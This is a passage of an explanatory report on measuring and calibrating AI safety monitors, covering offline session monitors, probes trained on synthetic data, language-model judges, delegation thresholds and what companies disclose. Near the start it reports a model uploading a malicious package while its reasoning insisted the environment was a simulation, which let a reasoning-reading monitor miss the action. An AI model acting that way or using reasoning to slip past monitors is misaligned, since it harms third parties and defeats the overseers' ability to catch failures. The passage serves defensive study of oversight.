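Anthropic also tested whether its offline monitor, a language model followed by a filter for false alarms, would have caught the first three incidents. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Its written reasoning contained repeated claims that the environment was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

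The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Calibration on past data would not reveal this weakness. One more failure with misleading reasoning among the 980,000 sessions in Monitor A's low group would be indistinguishable from random variation. If a new agent model made such failures common, recalibration could raise the probability for the whole group, but it couldn't separate these failures from the harmless sessions with the same score.

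Removing the reasoning is only a partial solution. In another incident, the monitor would have flagged the session only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Claude Code's classifier never receives the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic describes this kind of check as complementary to monitors that receive it.

A company could score sessions both with and without the reasoning and send those whose two scores differ greatly to reviewers. It should also test the monitor on constructed cases of misleading reasoning, because ordinary logs may contain none.

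### Probes and classifiers trained on synthetic data

Developers almost always train activation probes on synthetic conversations, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). The paper uses 6,462 conversations to test and compare probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions. How much training data a probe needs depends much more on covering the different kinds of case than on how difficult each kind is.

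Synthetic data also makes it harder to correct the probabilities. The usual base-rate correction doesn't account for differences between synthetic and real cases, so the engineer needs real labelled sessions to check the corrected probabilities.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) give an example of misleading raw probe scores in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*. They trained several probes on 8,000 synthetic conversations and tested them on four balanced data sets. Two probes had the same AUC, 0.810, but one was right 70% of the time and the other only 59%. Since both ranked the cases about equally well, the accuracy gap most likely arose because the second probe's scores were too high or too low for the cut-off.

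We can at least estimate a monitor's false alarm rate from real traffic. Nearly all ordinary sessions are harmless, so the share that a monitor flags is close to its false alarm rate if that rate is well above the base rate. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that the system refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The rate can differ in production, where two systems with thresholds set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic.

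The final system sent about 5.5% of production traffic to the second stage and refused 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million. The probability that a refusal is correct still depends on the base rate of harmful exchanges, which is unknown. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of those, 90 of the 500 refusals are correct. If only 1 in a million is harmful, about one of the 500 is correct.

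The evidence on detection comes from people paid to attack the system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. Earlier versions had between 0.009 and 0.019 per thousand. But a single event is compatible with any rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes all the earlier versions. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the final system is hard to defeat than that it is more robust than earlier versions.

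### Probabilities stated by language-model judges

A company can also ask a language model to read a session and estimate the probability that it contains a failure. Shen's and Hu's experiments showed that such estimates can be badly overconfident and that the right correction differs between tasks. The estimates may also reflect the wrong base rate. For example, a model prompted to look for suspicious behaviour might treat it as common and answer 30% for sessions of which only 1% contain a failure.

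Telling the judge that 1 session in 1,000 fails may help, but the engineer still has to check the judge's answers against labelled sessions. It is safer to treat the judge's stated probability as a score and recalibrate it like any other score.

Instructions can also act like class weights. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". This deliberately raises the share of actions it flags, as a heavier weight on failures would. An engineer knows the nominal factor of a class weight but has to measure the effect of an instruction.

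A score based on the probabilities the judge assigns to "yes" and "no" may work less well after the judge has reasoned at length, because its final word then mostly repeats the conclusion it has already reached. Running the judge several times and averaging its answers can recover some of the uncertainty, but it takes more compute. With either score, changing the prompt or the judge model can change what a score of 0.3 means, so the company needs to check calibration again after each change.

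### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

The cost calculation above uses the probability of failure to decide when a stronger model is worth paying for. Pona and colleagues instead try to predict how much the stronger model would improve the score. They define the delegation value of a case as

v = P(correct class, stronger model) − P(correct class, probe)

If a harmful conversation gets a 30% probability of harm from the probe and 90% from the stronger model, the value of escalating it is 0.6. The value is negative if the stronger model's probability is further from the truth than the probe's. The true class is unknown when the decision is made, so a second probe is trained to predict the value from the same activations.

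They then choose a threshold for this prediction using Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the policy breaks a chosen limit, such as sending more than 30% of cases to the stronger model. It keeps only the thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis using labelled or unlabelled calibration data. The company can get a guarantee on either the share of cases it delegates or accuracy, but not both.

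With a budget of 35%, this approach raised accuracy over delegating the cases where the probe was most uncertain, by 2.8 percentage points with a strong second model and 6.6 points with a weak one. With a budget of 80%, the method still delegated only about 35% of cases, because further calls to the weak model would have made the results worse.

The statistical test clearly improved reliability. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy, with no more than a 10% chance of falling short. Over 500 random splits of the data, their method fell short in 5.6%, compared with 43.6% for simply picking a threshold that had reached 80% on the calibration data. But their method found no acceptable policy in 34% of the splits, and when it did find one, it delegated about twice as many cases as the simpler approach.

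The budget guarantee should carry over well to rare failures because counting delegated cases requires no labels, but the accuracy guarantee does not carry over. The test sets were balanced, whereas at a base rate of 0.001, a monitor that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. A useful guarantee would limit the share of failures missed, which requires labelled failures. To show with 90% confidence that a monitor misses at most 20% of failures, a company needs at least 11 labelled failures, all of them caught. If the true miss rate is 10%, it needs about 70 labelled failures to have a good chance of showing this. Finding 70 by random sampling would take about 70,000 reviews and cost $1.4 million.

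The delegation value also doesn't account for whether a change in score changes the decision. Raising a failure's score from 0.30 to 0.60 counts as an improvement of 0.30, though the company would review the session either way. An increase from 0.001 to 0.004 counts as only 0.003, but it brings the session above the review threshold. A version for rare failures could predict the dollars saved instead.

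Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A new agent model can break that assumption overnight.

### What companies report about their monitors

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't currently judge how well companies' offline monitoring works. As far as its researchers know, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. GovAI asks companies to report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

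The first three figures together would give the detection rate of the whole pipeline. Suppose the monitor reads 25% of sessions and flags 90% of the failures it reads, a filter keeps 85% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the failures they see. The pipeline then catches 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 15% of failures. The rates can be multiplied because each applies to failures that passed the previous step. A company that reported only the 90% would make the pipeline seem much more effective than it is.

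Companies sometimes test only part of such a system. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to say that a test of its training monitor had covered one key component, not the full system. Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss real warnings as false positives. In August, Anthropic said this had happened with some of its automated warnings about flawed training environments, which kept those environments in use longer.

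A delayed review can't prevent damage that has already happened. If half the damage occurs before anyone reads the transcript, reviewing a failed session saves $5,000 instead of $10,000, and the threshold rises to 0.004. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed to Congress went undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

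A classifier's measured miss rate can change several-fold depending on how realistic the test attacks are. The Claude Code classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, but 17% of dangerous actions from real sessions. After Apollo Research, a safety company, helped improve a later version, its miss rate on another set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

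### When to act on the probability

A company can reasonably let a predicted probability decide which cases to escalate if it meets these conditions:

- The probability refers to the thing the company will act on, such as a whole session, and to a clearly defined kind of failure.
- The company has checked it on labelled cases that reached that stage of the pipeline, using the current agent, monitor and prompts.
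- The check included enough failures, both overall and near the threshold, to rule out an error large enough to change the decision.
- Random audits cover the sessions that the monitor scores as safe.
- The company has sent realistic planted failures, including new kinds, through the whole pipeline and knows how many reach a reviewer who recognises them.

If a probability fails any of these conditions, the company can still use the scores to rank sessions and decide which to review within a fixed budget. It should describe the results as counts. Suppose reviewers find 400 failures in the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions, and a random audit of 10,000 of the remaining 999,000 finds 6. The company can say that it caught 400 failures and probably missed between 220 and 1,300, so it probably caught between 24% and 65% of all failures.

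The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on the monitor's probabilities being right. Even 220 missed failures would cost $2.2 million, so the company has a reason to spend more on reviews.
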